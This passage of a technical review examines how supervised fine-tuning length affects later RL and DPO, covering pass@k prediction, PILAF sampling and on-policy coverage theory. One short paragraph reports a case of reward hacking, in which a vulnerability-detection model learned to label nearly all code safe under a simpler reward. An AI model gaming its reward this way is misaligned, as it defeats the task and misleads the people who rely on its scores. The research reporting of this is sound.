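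The result was weaker in a second model, Qwen3-8B, trained to handle customer-service requests with tools. On retail tasks, the version with moderate SFT finished at 78.3% and the overtrained one at 70.3%. The paper's text describes the overtrained version as behind on airline tasks too, but in the published results it was ahead, at 19.9% against 16.1%. The gap across all benchmarks was only 1.3 points.

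### Gain and final score

A model that starts RL with a higher score can gain less than one that starts lower and still end up at least as good, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean that longer supervised training did harm.

In *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues varied the number of epochs and, in separate runs of one epoch each, the number of different examples, from 50,000 to 400,000. Maths accuracy rose steadily with more examples, and the gain from RL again shrank, even though SFT never repeated an example. At least some of the shrinkage must therefore come from SFT teaching the model what RL would otherwise have taught it. The final scores reported by Kang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues are better evidence of harm, because they were sometimes worse after longer SFT.

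*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes the distinction explicit by splitting the best achievable final score into two parts:

$$A_{\text{post}} = P_{\text{sft}} + PL_{\text{rl}}$$

Here $P_{\text{sft}}$ is the score after SFT and $PL_{\text{rl}}$ is the most that RL can add. Longer SFT is worthwhile as long as it raises $P_{\text{sft}}$ by more than it lowers $PL_{\text{rl}}$. Switching to RL while the model was still underfitted produced large gains, but RL soon stopped improving the model. The final scores reached only 92.0 on ARC-C and 51.0 on GPQA-D, two sets of science questions. The best time to switch was usually the stable stage between underfitting and overfitting. Severe overfitting reduced how much RL could add. On one dataset, though, a mildly overfitted model had the best final score, because its higher SFT score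 more than made up for the smaller gain from RL.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, going from 2 to 32 epochs raised the SFT score by 0.9 points but cut the gain from RL by 3.0, so the final score was about 2.1 points lower. A developer who compared the two models only on SFT score would have chosen the 32-epoch one.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization* as evidence that early-stage checkpoints are better starting points for RL. That is an odd summary of a paper that warns against switching to RL too early. The survey's advice makes more sense as a recommendation to stop SFT before severe overfitting. *SignalReasoner* did something like this by running all its SFT-then-RL experiments from an intermediate checkpoint.

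### Measurements that predict the result

Trying RL from every checkpoint is expensive, so Kang and colleagues looked for something they could measure beforehand. One candidate was the loss on held-out demonstrations. Another was pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If $c$ out of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

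The fraction is the chance that $k$ randomly chosen answers are all wrong. Kang and colleagues used $n = 256$ and $k = 64$. A problem with 4 correct answers out of 256 has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%.

They fitted a straight line to the results of some models and used it to predict the final scores of the rest. The table shows how much of the variation in final scores each prediction explained, for models trained with different numbers of examples and epochs.

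| Measured before RL | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Held-out loss | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Pass@64 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

Held-out loss predicted the final score well in both cases, which supports the idea that overfitting matters. But these figures come from 16 Llama models and 10 Mistral models, and the estimates for Mistral are very uncertain. The models with lower held-out loss had often been trained on more varied data, which could improve the final score for other reasons. Held-out loss also can't be used to compare models trained on different SFT datasets, since some datasets are harder to predict. For those comparisons, Kang and colleagues used pass@64, which explained 92% of the variation for Llama and 98% for Mistral.

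Pass@64 probably works because GRPO learns only from groups whose answers earn different rewards. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 50% if one solves every problem half the time and the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With groups of eight answers, 99% of the first model's groups contain both right and wrong answers, while none of the second model's do. Pass@64 reveals the difference because it is nearly 100% for the first model and 50% for the second. The 32-epoch model of Liu and colleagues differed from their 2-epoch model in the same direction, though much less, with a higher pass@1 and a lower score over several attempts.

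### Closely fitted models that RL could still improve

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, fitted a model extremely closely to its SFT data without harming later RL. They wrote biographies of invented people and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on two skills, recalling facts from training and reading facts in the prompt. They then used RL to train it on questions that required both. The prompt might name a company's new editor, and the model would have to recall who the editor's business partner was and what the partner did for a living.

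In one experiment, RL started from four SFT checkpoints, with training losses of about 0.44, 0.16, 0.05 and 0.0004. Results after RL improved up to the third checkpoint and then levelled off. The fourth had almost memorised its training data, and its average entropy on the test questions had fallen from 0.129 to 0.071, but it did no worse after RL than the third.

An important limit of this result is that the SFT questions differed from the RL questions. When Cheng and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model directly on the combined questions, it reached 90% on familiar chains of relations but only 18% on questions involving a relation absent from the training questions. RL did little to fix this. In one comparison on unfamiliar relations, it raised a directly trained model's score from 26% to 33%, but raised the score of a model with the separate skills from 22% to 51%. Over three repeated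 runs, the final scores averaged 32% and 49%.

Low entropy doesn't explain this difference. In one pair of models, the directly trained model and the model with separate skills began RL with almost the same entropy, 0.072 and 0.071. RL then reduced entropy to 0.061 in the directly trained model and 0.029 in the model with separate skills, which also answered better. RL seems to have helped more when a model had learned useful components than when it had learned to answer particular kinds of question, regardless of how confident the model was.

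In *EvoLM* and in the maths experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, RL used much the same kind of problem as SFT. An overtrained model had already learned to strongly favour particular ways of answering the questions used in RL. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, although nobody has tested it by varying both the length of SFT and the similarity of the RL task in one experiment.

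### Different kinds of evidence for overfitting

The number of epochs is a poor measure of overfitting because the amount of data in an epoch varies between datasets. In *EvoLM*, one epoch was 100,000 examples, so 32 epochs showed the model 3.2 million. A dataset of 15,000 examples would have to be repeated almost seven times to match one *EvoLM* epoch.

Kang and colleagues saw overfitting in the held-out loss, which rose sharply as they repeated their data. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on near-zero training loss and low entropy as signs of overfitting, but their 32-epoch model was still slightly better at maths before RL. Cheng and colleagues also tracked the training loss. A model can reach a very low training loss on data with few possible correct answers and still do well on new examples, so their fourth checkpoint may not have been overfitted.

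Long SFT can also cause damage while held-out loss is still falling. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a harder test. Accuracy on the harder test peaked early in SFT and then declined, even though accuracy and held-out loss under the original rule kept improving. Jin and colleagues call this forgetting and say it isn't overfitting.

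They then ran PPO from many checkpoints, numbered up to 1,600. RL recovered some of the lost ability, but only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, and it rarely did better than the early SFT peak. In a broader experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on tasks outside the training domain similarly fell from 55.3 to 51.1 during SFT, and RL then raised it to 54.6.

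Jin and colleagues attribute the limits to the balance of rewards. RL worked when roughly 40% to 80% of the model's answers were correct. Early checkpoints earned too few rewards, and late ones made too few mistakes. A late checkpoint can therefore be a poor starting point just because the RL problems have become too easy for it. Harder problems might fix that, but they would help much less if the model gives the same answer every time. None of the studies comparing SFT lengths separates these two causes by adjusting RL problem difficulty for each checkpoint.

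The base model's ability also matters. Some of the studies of image-handling models that Yu and colleagues review found that SFT helps later RL when the base model is weak and can hurt when it is already strong. This would fit the contrast between Mistral and Qwen3 in Kang and colleagues' experiments. But a model's strength depends on the task. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) found that RL without SFT did much worse than RL after SFT for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learning to find security flaws in code.

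### The missing KL measurements

Kang and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient to zero, as did Li and colleagues in their RL runs. The SFT model was therefore only the starting policy in these runs, and there was no reference policy. This means a penalty for moving away from overfitted behaviour can't explain why longer SFT led to lower scores. The harm must have come from the starting policy itself, through what it could sample or how easily its weights could change. The harm might well have been greater if the overfitted model had also been the reference in a KL penalty.

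Liu and colleagues included a KL term, but they compared the models by accuracy, gradient size and weight change. Weight change is not a substitute for KL divergence, because a small change in the weights can alter the probabilities of responses much more than a large one. Their 32-epoch model might have moved a shorter distance along the same reward-KL curve as the 2-epoch model, or it might have been on a lower curve. Only a lower curve would mean KL inefficiency, and telling the two apart would require measuring reward at several divergences from a common reference.

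The final scores also don't show whether an overtrained model would level off at a lower score or just learns more slowly. Kang and colleagues trained for three epochs of RL, which took up to five days per run, so continuing every run until it stopped improving would have taken a lot of compute time.

Li and colleagues come closest to studying a faulty reward, because no program can check whether a model has understood a security flaw. Their main reward came from another language model, which compared the trained model's explanation with the documented cause of the flaw. They also tried a simpler reward for naming the right type of flaw. Naming the type is much harder than recognising safe code, so the model learned to label nearly everything safe, and its real performance dropped sharply. This is a clear case of a policy exploiting its reward, but they didn't vary the length of SFT in that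 experiment, so it is still unknown whether longer SFT makes such exploitation more or less likely.

### DPO and RL from the same SFT runs

Li and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison between DPO and on-policy RL. Their data pair C and C++ code that has a known flaw with the repaired version. The model scores a point only if it finds the flaw in the original and recognises that the repaired code no longer has it. They saved checkpoints during five epochs of SFT and used them as starting points for DPO, GRPO and ORPO. ORPO combines preference training with a continued SFT loss and needs no reference policy.

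| Next stage | Starting points compared | Relative difference in final score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Epoch 5 against epoch 1 | +34.9% |
| ORPO | Epoch 5 against epoch 1 | +14.5% |
| GRPO | Epoch 5 against epoch 3 | −9.1% |

DPO and ORPO improved consistently with longer SFT, so the different starting points in the table don't explain why GRPO got worse with it. The chance that GRPO's model would solve a pair at least once in eight attempts also fell sharply after the longer SFT. In one example, the code allocated memory without checking whether the allocation had failed. The model that began GRPO at epoch 3 considered that possibility and found the flaw, while the one that began at epoch 5 did not.

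GRPO depends on the current policy to produce better answers during training, so a loss of variety directly harms training. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it can keep learning from a good response even if the policy has stopped producing it. This is a plausible reason for the different results, and it fits the drop over eight attempts. But the evidence comes from one model and one task, with only five epochs of SFT. The SFT score was still improving at the end, so there is no sign that overfitting had hurt the model's own accuracy.

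The 34.9% also measures the final score rather than what DPO added. In the team's overall comparison, the original model scored 7.5%, rising to 15.0% after SFT and 16.9% after DPO. If the last two scores are for five epochs of SFT, then DPO after one epoch of SFT reached only about 12.6%, below the 15.0% from five epochs of SFT alone. In that case, most of the improvement could have come from the better SFT model. The result shows that stopping SFT early was a bad choice for this task, but the gain from DPO could still have shrunk with longer SFT.

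This result doesn't necessarily contradict Ren and Sutherland's finding that log probabilities fall faster during DPO after longer SFT, because they measured the log probabilities of fixed responses, not the quality of the model's own answers. Li and colleagues also divided each response's log ratio by its length, which the standard DPO loss doesn't do.

The source of the pairs may matter more. For each DPO run, Li and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from the SFT model and paired good ones with bad ones. Because the rejected responses came from the starting policy, squeezing should be limited. Pairs from another model could include rejected responses that long SFT had made very unlikely, and five epochs of SFT might then be a worse start for DPO than one.

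## Sampling response pairs from an overfitted policy

When an overfitted policy generates its own response pairs, it mostly produces near-copies of one response. A different sampling scheme can add responses that a fixed dataset lacks, whereas importance weighting can only make better use of the responses already there. PILAF (policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback) is the only sampling scheme designed with DPO in mind that has a published test starting from an overfitted policy. Feng and colleagues presented it at ICML in July 2025 and compared it with three simpler schemes.

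### Four ways to generate a pair

Vanilla sampling draws both responses independently from the current policy. It is the usual choice in academic work.

Best-and-worst-of-N sampling draws several responses, typically eight, and compares the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Normally a reward model has to score all eight. Feng and colleagues wanted the method to work with a labeller who could only compare two responses, so they used the policy's own implicit reward to pick the two.

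Hybrid sampling draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster et al., 2024) combines this with an extra term in the DPO loss to give XPO. The term makes the responses sampled from the reference policy less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses.

PILAF uses vanilla sampling half the time. Otherwise, it draws one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference and one from a version pulled back towards it.

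The table gives the compute needed for each pair, in units of one response generated by one model. The last two columns show the schemes applied to the toy case with responses A, B and C. The overfitted policy gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the broad reference gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and C is the best response.

| Scheme | Generation cost | Responses labelled | Pairs per 1,000 with two different responses | Pairs per 1,000 comparing C with another response |
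|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 2 | 2 | 39 | 10 |
| Best and worst of 8, by implicit reward | 8 | 2 | 149 | 37 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 2 | 407 | 104 |
| PILAF, β = 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 41 | 10 |

A vanilla pair takes 2 units of compute. A pair with one pushed and one pulled response takes 4, because both models have to run at every token, so PILAF averages 3 per pair.

Hybrid sampling does by far the best because the reference still produces the responses that overfitting has suppressed. PILAF hardly differs from vanilla sampling because a small $\beta$ makes its push small. At $\beta = 1$, the pulled-back version would be the reference, and PILAF's figures would rise to 220 and 55. Best-and-worst sampling helps only because it draws more responses. Its scores are misleading because overfitting has raised A's probability relative to the reference, so the implicit reward ranks A first and C joint last.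 The label can still correct this if C is among the eight responses.

All these figures depend on the reference being broader than the starting policy. If the overfitted model is also the reference, the four schemes start out equivalent, because both halves of a hybrid pair come from the same distribution, every implicit reward is zero, and PILAF has no difference between the models to extrapolate. This is why Feng and colleagues began their iterative comparison in the second round, after a first round of vanilla sampling.

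Drawing more candidates from the policy only partly solves the problem. *AERO* (November 2026) still took all its candidates, 20 per prompt, from the latest policy. In the toy case, 20 draws from the overfitted policy would still usually miss C. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) optimises the choice of comparisons under a limited labelling budget, but selection can't add a response that the model never generated. Careful selection may not add much even with an ordinary policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared ways of selecting pairs from on-policy candidates in online DPO at a fixed budget and found that random selection was hard to beat.

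### PILAF one token at a time

Let $h_\pi$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the logits that the policy and the reference assign to the next token. PILAF generates its two altered responses from

$$\pi^+ = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\beta)\,h_\pi - \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \pi^- = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1-\beta)\,h_\pi + \beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The $\beta$ is the same as in the DPO loss, so it needs no separate tuning. If the policy gives a token a higher probability than the reference does, that token becomes more likely under $\pi^+$ and less likely under $\pi^-$.

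Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position. The overfitted policy gives them 98% and 2%, and the reference gives them 70% and 30%. The log odds of the common token are 3.89 under the policy and 0.85 under the reference, a difference of 3.04. With $\beta = 0.1$, PILAF moves the policy's log odds by a tenth of this difference in each direction. The rarer token's probability changes from 2% to 1.5% under $\pi^+$ and to 2.7% under $\pi^-$.

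This small change adds up over a long response. Over 100 such positions, $\pi^-$ produces on average 1.2 more of the rarer tokens than $\pi^+$. Two vanilla samples would typically differ by about 2 by chance, so the deliberate difference is hard to notice. Over 900 positions, the deliberate difference grows to about 11 tokens, while the chance difference grows only to about 6. The labeller is then mostly judging whether the policy should behave more or less like the reference.

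That question is useful for an overfitted policy because the habits it has acquired are what separate it from a broader reference. If labellers prefer the response from $\pi^-$, the update weakens those habits. With vanilla sampling, the policy gets the same information only through chance differences between its samples. This account is an inference from the formula, and nobody has tested it directly.

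The effect also depends on the decoding settings. Feng and colleagues generated all their responses with nucleus sampling at 0.95, which samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that covers 95% of the probability. In the example, the common token alone exceeds 95% under the policy, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, so none of them would produce the rarer one. At other positions, the cut-off enlarges the effect of a small change in probability. If the policy gives the common token 95.5% and the reference gives it 70%, vanilla sampling never produces the alternative, but $\pi^-$ raises the alternative's probability to 5.5%, which is enough to keep it in the set.

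### The gradient theorem

PILAF simplifies a theoretical scheme called T-PILAF, which tilts the probabilities of whole responses instead of individual tokens. T-PILAF samples each response in proportion to its probability under the policy, multiplied or divided by the exponential of its implicit reward. PILAF also fixes the share of vanilla pairs at one half, whereas T-PILAF calculates it for each prompt.

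The tilt comes from a mismatch between two gradients. For a pair of responses, let $\Delta^*$ be the true difference in reward and $\hat\Delta$ the difference in implicit reward. The pair contributes to the gradient of the DPO loss in proportion to $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\hat\Delta)$, but to the gradient of the true objective $J$ in proportion to $\Delta^* - \hat\Delta$. The sigmoid is nearly flat when differences are large, so DPO learns too little from pairs with a large difference in implicit reward.

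T-PILAF makes up for this by sampling such pairs more often. It multiplies each pair's probability under vanilla sampling by a factor proportional to $1/\sigma'(\hat\Delta)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. This factor is 5.5 times as large for pairs with an implicit reward difference of 3 as for pairs with no difference. Feng and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss then moves the policy in the direction that increases $J$ fastest, apart from an error at most proportional to the average of $(\Delta^* - \hat\Delta)^2$.

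The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the rewards and their gradients are bounded, and that the loss gives each prompt a particular weight. It applies to the expected loss, which amounts to having unlimited labels. Its error bound grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

An overfitted start is a hard case for this theorem because the implicit rewards are wrong before training begins. In the toy case with the broad reference and $\beta = 1$, A's implicit reward is 3.5 higher than C's, but A's true reward is 2 lower. T-PILAF makes DPO push C above A about 5.4 times as hard as the gradient of $J$ would, but push C above B about as hard as that gradient would. Vanilla sampling distorts the balance between these pairs much less, by a factor of about 1.5, and in the opposite direction.

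So the gradient under T-PILAF is the less faithful of the two here. It pushes the policy away from the overfitted response more strongly than a faithful gradient would. This probably helps, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would.

Feng and colleagues also prove that, with many labels, T-PILAF makes the errors in the learned parameters smallest in the directions where $J$ is most sensitive, and that the shortfall in $J$ shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the number of labels. They present their overfitted-start experiment as a test of this theory. But the result requires that the model can represent the true reward exactly, and it measures variation among responses from the optimal policy. It therefore describes learning near the optimum better than recovery from a poor start.

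### PILAF from an ordinary and an overfitted start

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The resulting SFT model was the reference in every experiment. They used Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, instead of human labellers to label training pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model. It also provided the true reward for evaluation on about 8,550 test prompts.

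They ran online DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and compared the four schemes, using XPO's modified loss with hybrid sampling. In a second experiment, they replaced the starting policy with one that was overfitted to a fixed off-policy dataset. The table gives the final results, with KL divergence in nats.

| Scheme | Ordinary start: reward | KL | J | Overfitted start: reward | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
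| Vanilla | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 | −3.95 | 39.85 | −7.93 |
| Best and worst of 8 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 | −4.49 | 27.90 | −7.28 |
| Hybrid | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 | −6.00 | 18.20 | −7.82 |
| PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 | −3.54 | 26.45 | −6.19 |

$J$ is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. The published $J$ matches this formula in every row except hybrid sampling from the ordinary start, where the formula gives −8.07 and the published value is −8.96. Hybrid sampling comes last in that experiment with either value.

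From the overfitted start, PILAF finished with 0.41 more reward than vanilla sampling and 13.4 nats less divergence. It also finished with 0.95 more reward than best-and-worst sampling at a similar divergence, and used less than half the compute to generate responses. From the ordinary start, PILAF reached almost the same reward as vanilla sampling with 6 nats less divergence. Its advantage over vanilla sampling in $J$ was 0.69 from the ordinary start and 1.74 from the overfitted one. Lower divergence accounts for about three quarters of the 1.74, and higher reward accounts for the rest.

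During training with vanilla sampling, the KL divergence rose quickly while the gains in reward shrank. PILAF's divergence fluctuated early on before the run settled at a better point. The hybrid run's divergence fell, as one would expect of a policy returning to a broader reference, but its reward improved little.

The poor reward of the hybrid run is surprising given how well hybrid sampling covers the alternatives in the toy case. One likely reason is that the SFT model's responses are usually worse than the trained policy's, so the labeller can easily predict the winner and the policy learns little about how to improve on its best answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives some support for this, reporting that DPO with an 8-billion-parameter model led to higher rewards when the preferred responses were the best of several samples,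 chosen by a reward model, rather than those in the original dataset. Feng and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the policy model still biases hybrid sampling. The modified loss may also have mattered, since no run used hybrid sampling with ordinary DPO.

### KL inefficiency and what the experiment leaves open

The vanilla sampling result is a clear case of KL inefficiency. PILAF reached a higher true reward at a lower divergence, using the same starting policy, reference and oracle. The result isn't overoptimisation in the strict sense, because the oracle's reward didn't fall. A flattening curve could be the beginning of overoptimisation, but establishing that would require the proxy reward (in DPO, the implicit reward), which Feng and colleagues don't report. The same reward model was also both labeller and judge, so a policy that learned to exploit its flaws would appear to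 improve.

The final figures probably somewhat understate how well vanilla sampling can perform. If its reward was nearly flat while its divergence kept rising, stopping earlier would have improved $J$. But to match PILAF's $J$ with its final reward unchanged, the vanilla run would have needed a divergence of about 22 nats, little more than half its actual final divergence. Comparing the two runs at matched divergences would show how much early stopping could reduce PILAF's advantage.

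Comparing the two halves of the table is much riskier. All four schemes finished with a higher reward from the overfitted start, and PILAF finished 1.34 higher than in its ordinary run. This is odd, because Feng and colleagues call the overfitted policy a poor initial point. They don't give the reward or divergence of either starting policy, or say whether both sets of runs used the same number of steps. The difference could therefore reflect longer training, or the overfitted policy might already have scored well with the oracle.

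The February 2025 version of the paper also doesn't specify whether the policy overfitted through SFT or through offline DPO, and it omits the size of the fixed dataset, the number of epochs and the loss on held-out examples. Several epochs of offline DPO on preference data could easily raise both reward and divergence, which would fit the final figures. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, the experiment is about recovery from too much offline preference training rather than too much imitation of demonstrations, and the result may not apply to an overfitted SFT model.

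Each result appears to come from a single run. Feng and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. The gap of 13.4 nats between PILAF and vanilla sampling is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, especially since the same ordering appeared from the ordinary start and in their iterative experiment. After the second round of the iterative experiment, PILAF had a reward of −9.80 at 25.0 nats and vanilla sampling had −10.16 at 35.2. PILAF had reached the other schemes' final rewards about halfway through that round.

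Feng and colleagues suggest that PILAF's exploration lets it escape a poor region of the loss landscape in which vanilla sampling stays trapped. The curves are equally consistent with vanilla sampling learning more slowly. Much longer training would distinguish the two explanations, because a policy that was only learning slowly would eventually catch up. Feng and colleagues also extend their conclusion to starting policies that were deliberately made bad, which they didn't test.

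A simpler explanation is that PILAF improves the reward-KL trade-off from any starting policy, and can improve it more when that policy is far from the reference. PILAF shifts the logits in proportion to the difference between the policy's logits and the reference's, so the shifts are larger for a policy that has drifted further. Measuring how often each sampling scheme produces responses that the overfitted policy had suppressed would help to distinguish this explanation from the escape hypothesis.

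### Whether sampling changes the solution

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that when preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO reaches different solutions depending on which policy the response pairs are sampled from, and more data doesn't remove the difference. If preferences do fit the model exactly, the source of the pairs doesn't matter given unlimited labels.

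When preferences form a cycle, the policy that DPO learns can depend on how the response pairs are sampled, even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose people prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, each 60% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce all three figures. If all three responses are equally common in the data, the preferences cancel out, DPO gives every response the same implicit reward, and the policy stays at the reference. If the overfitted policy supplies the pairs, nearly all the useful comparisons involve A. B usually beats A and C usually loses to it, so B's implicit reward ends up 0.40 above A's and C's ends up 0.39 below. With the broad reference and $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of A, B and C then move from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06.

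Chen and colleagues consider it extremely restrictive to assume that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because real judgements can be inconsistent or depend on context. Different people may also care about different qualities, which can make their combined preferences cyclic even when each person is consistent. With human labels, an overfitted sampling policy could therefore shift the final policy as well as slow its training.

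This can't easily explain the PILAF results, however, because the experiment's labels followed the Bradley-Terry model by design. In the ideal case, every sampling scheme would therefore have led to the same policy. The large differences between the schemes must come mainly from limited training and data, or from breaking another of the theorem's conditions. One such condition is that the sampling policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Nucleus sampling breaks this condition by discarding unlikely tokens, and an overfitted policy has more tokens below the cut-off. The labels then don't constrain the responses that the policy never produces.

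Chen and colleagues also find that skewed sampling tends to make the solution more concentrated. Their strongest version of this result is for IPO. For DPO they prove the weaker result that a small change in sampling towards more even coverage, or towards the response with the lowest implicit reward, reduces a weighted average of the gaps between implicit rewards. An overfitted policy that generates its own comparisons has very uneven coverage, so its sampling could make it even more concentrated. But the DPO result applies only to small changes around a given sampling distribution, and switching from vanilla to hybrid sampling is a large change.

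Sampling from an overfitted policy does less harm over several rounds if the reference stays fixed. In each round, exact IPO multiplies the reference's probability for a response by $\exp(w/\beta)$, where $w$ is the response's average win rate. The sampling policy affects only the win rates. In the original toy case with $\beta = 1$, one round changes the overfitted policy's probabilities from 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 to 0.53, 0.34 and 0.13. Further rounds hardly change them, so almost none of the overfitted start's effect remains after the first update.

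This is an example of a general result. Chen and colleagues prove that iterative IPO reaches the same policy from every starting policy that gives each response some probability, provided that the updates are small enough. In the toy case, a $\beta$ above about 0.25 is sufficient. The condition can become much stricter as the number of possible responses grows, and in practice that number is almost unlimited.

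The outcome is much worse when each new policy also becomes the next reference. If preferences rank the responses consistently, the policy eventually gives the top one every time. Chen and colleagues simulated these rounds on preference matrices built from a public dataset of rated responses, with four responses per prompt. In the 4,924 consistently ranked cases, the policy's final entropy was lower when they used more on-policy sampling, larger updates or a reference that followed the policy more closely.

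The recovery after one round depends on knowing the exact win rate of every response, however rarely the policy produces it. With only about ten comparisons of C in a thousand pairs, unlucky labels could make C look worse than A. If the policy produced C only once in a million responses, a thousand pairs would usually contain no comparisons of it. An update from a realistic number of labels may therefore retain the effect of a concentrated starting policy, which an exact update would remove.

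### Coverage that improves from round to round

With on-policy sampling, a better policy also generates better data. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. It measures coverage with a number that rises as the sampling policy's responses become less informative about the target policy, so lower is better. If the first batch of labels is large enough for the given coverage, the updated policy is closer to the target. Its samples are then more informative, so the next update gets closer still, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

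Offline DPO keeps the coverage it started with. Let $C$ be the worst coverage among policies within a distance $R$ of the target, and $\varepsilon$ the error one is willing to accept. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the total numbers of labels are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

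With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about a million labels offline and 40,000 on-policy. The offline figure is a lower bound for the hardest cases, so offline training may need fewer labels in practice.

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on two tasks. They first trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using either five rounds of on-policy DPO or five epochs of offline DPO on the first round's data. Across five runs of each, the on-policy models kept improving, while the offline models stopped improving early and got worse after the first epoch. On general chat, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.0%. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised this to 45.4%, and three epochs of offline DPO to 41.3%.

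These experiments are evidence that fresh samples help, but they don't measure coverage or KL divergence, and they start from ordinary models. A useful further experiment would be to take the summarisation model that had deteriorated under offline DPO, switch it to on-policy sampling and measure how quickly it recovers.

When the starting policy is concentrated, whether training makes progress depends on the size of the first batch. Offline and on-policy training both need roughly $C$ labels before any progress is guaranteed in theory, and $C$ can grow exponentially with $R$. If the starting policy produces an important kind of response once in a million samples, it takes about 500,000 pairs on average to see it once. An overfitted policy might never start learning, although coverage improves quickly once it does.

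Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can fail badly even with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy that gives the better response so rarely that online DPO may well miss it. With a fixed positive probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best possible $J$ for as many as $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ comparisons, which is about 260 at $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, which applies once a batch is large enough, because reaching that size takes too long in the case Xie and colleagues construct.

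Both analyses start from the reference policy. If overfitting in that policy makes the target poor, on-policy DPO could converge quickly to a poor policy. No sampling scheme can correct this, because better samples only bring the policy closer to the same target.

If only the starting policy is overfitted, the target is sound and the coverage argument probably still applies. The proof for a single round requires the current policy to be within a known distance of the target, but doesn't require it to be the reference. An overfitted start increases that distance, so the first batch must be larger. But Xie and colleagues note that vanilla sampling, which draws both responses from the current policy, can fail when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference covers good responses well.

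This is why XPO takes its second response from the reference. Its guarantee also depends on coverability, which measures how well the best sampling distribution could cover every policy under consideration. In the toy case this is at most 3, because sampling the three responses equally gives each a third of the samples. The figure for sampling from the concentrated policy is 200. In theory, XPO with the right settings can therefore avoid needing exponentially more samples when the reference is poor.

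XPO's loss is not guaranteed to have a single minimum, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ shrinks. The extra term also has little effect on the responses an overfitted policy is most confident in, where it is most needed. If a response has a probability of 0.98, a gradient step to lower its log probability reduces its logit by only 0.02 times the step size. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that the bonuses in two closely related methods can fail to favour underexplored responses when training includes a KL penalty. In a small experiment by Xie and colleagues, XPO matched other DPO variants with significantly less preference data, but it got the lowest reward in both of PILAF's online experiments.

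Kim and colleagues propose another mixture, which takes half the samples from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to make comparisons as informative as possible. In their simplified model, two rounds are enough with this mixture, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the starting policy covers good responses. A concentrated starting policy would therefore do no lasting harm, as long as the reference defined a good target. Finding the fixed distribution requires optimising over the possible responses to every prompt, which is feasible for a small set of responses but not for free-form text. They didn't test the method on a language model.

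## Regularisation and what it is anchored to

Better sampling brings training closer to the solution that the reference policy defines, but it can't correct a bad reference policy. Regularisation changes that solution. Most regularisers penalise the policy for moving away from an anchor, usually the reference policy or a set of demonstrations. Others correct the reward where it is likely to be wrong, without restricting how far the policy moves. An overfitted model is most harmful as an anchor, because the penalty then preserves its mistakes.

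### The strength of the KL penalty and the choice of reference

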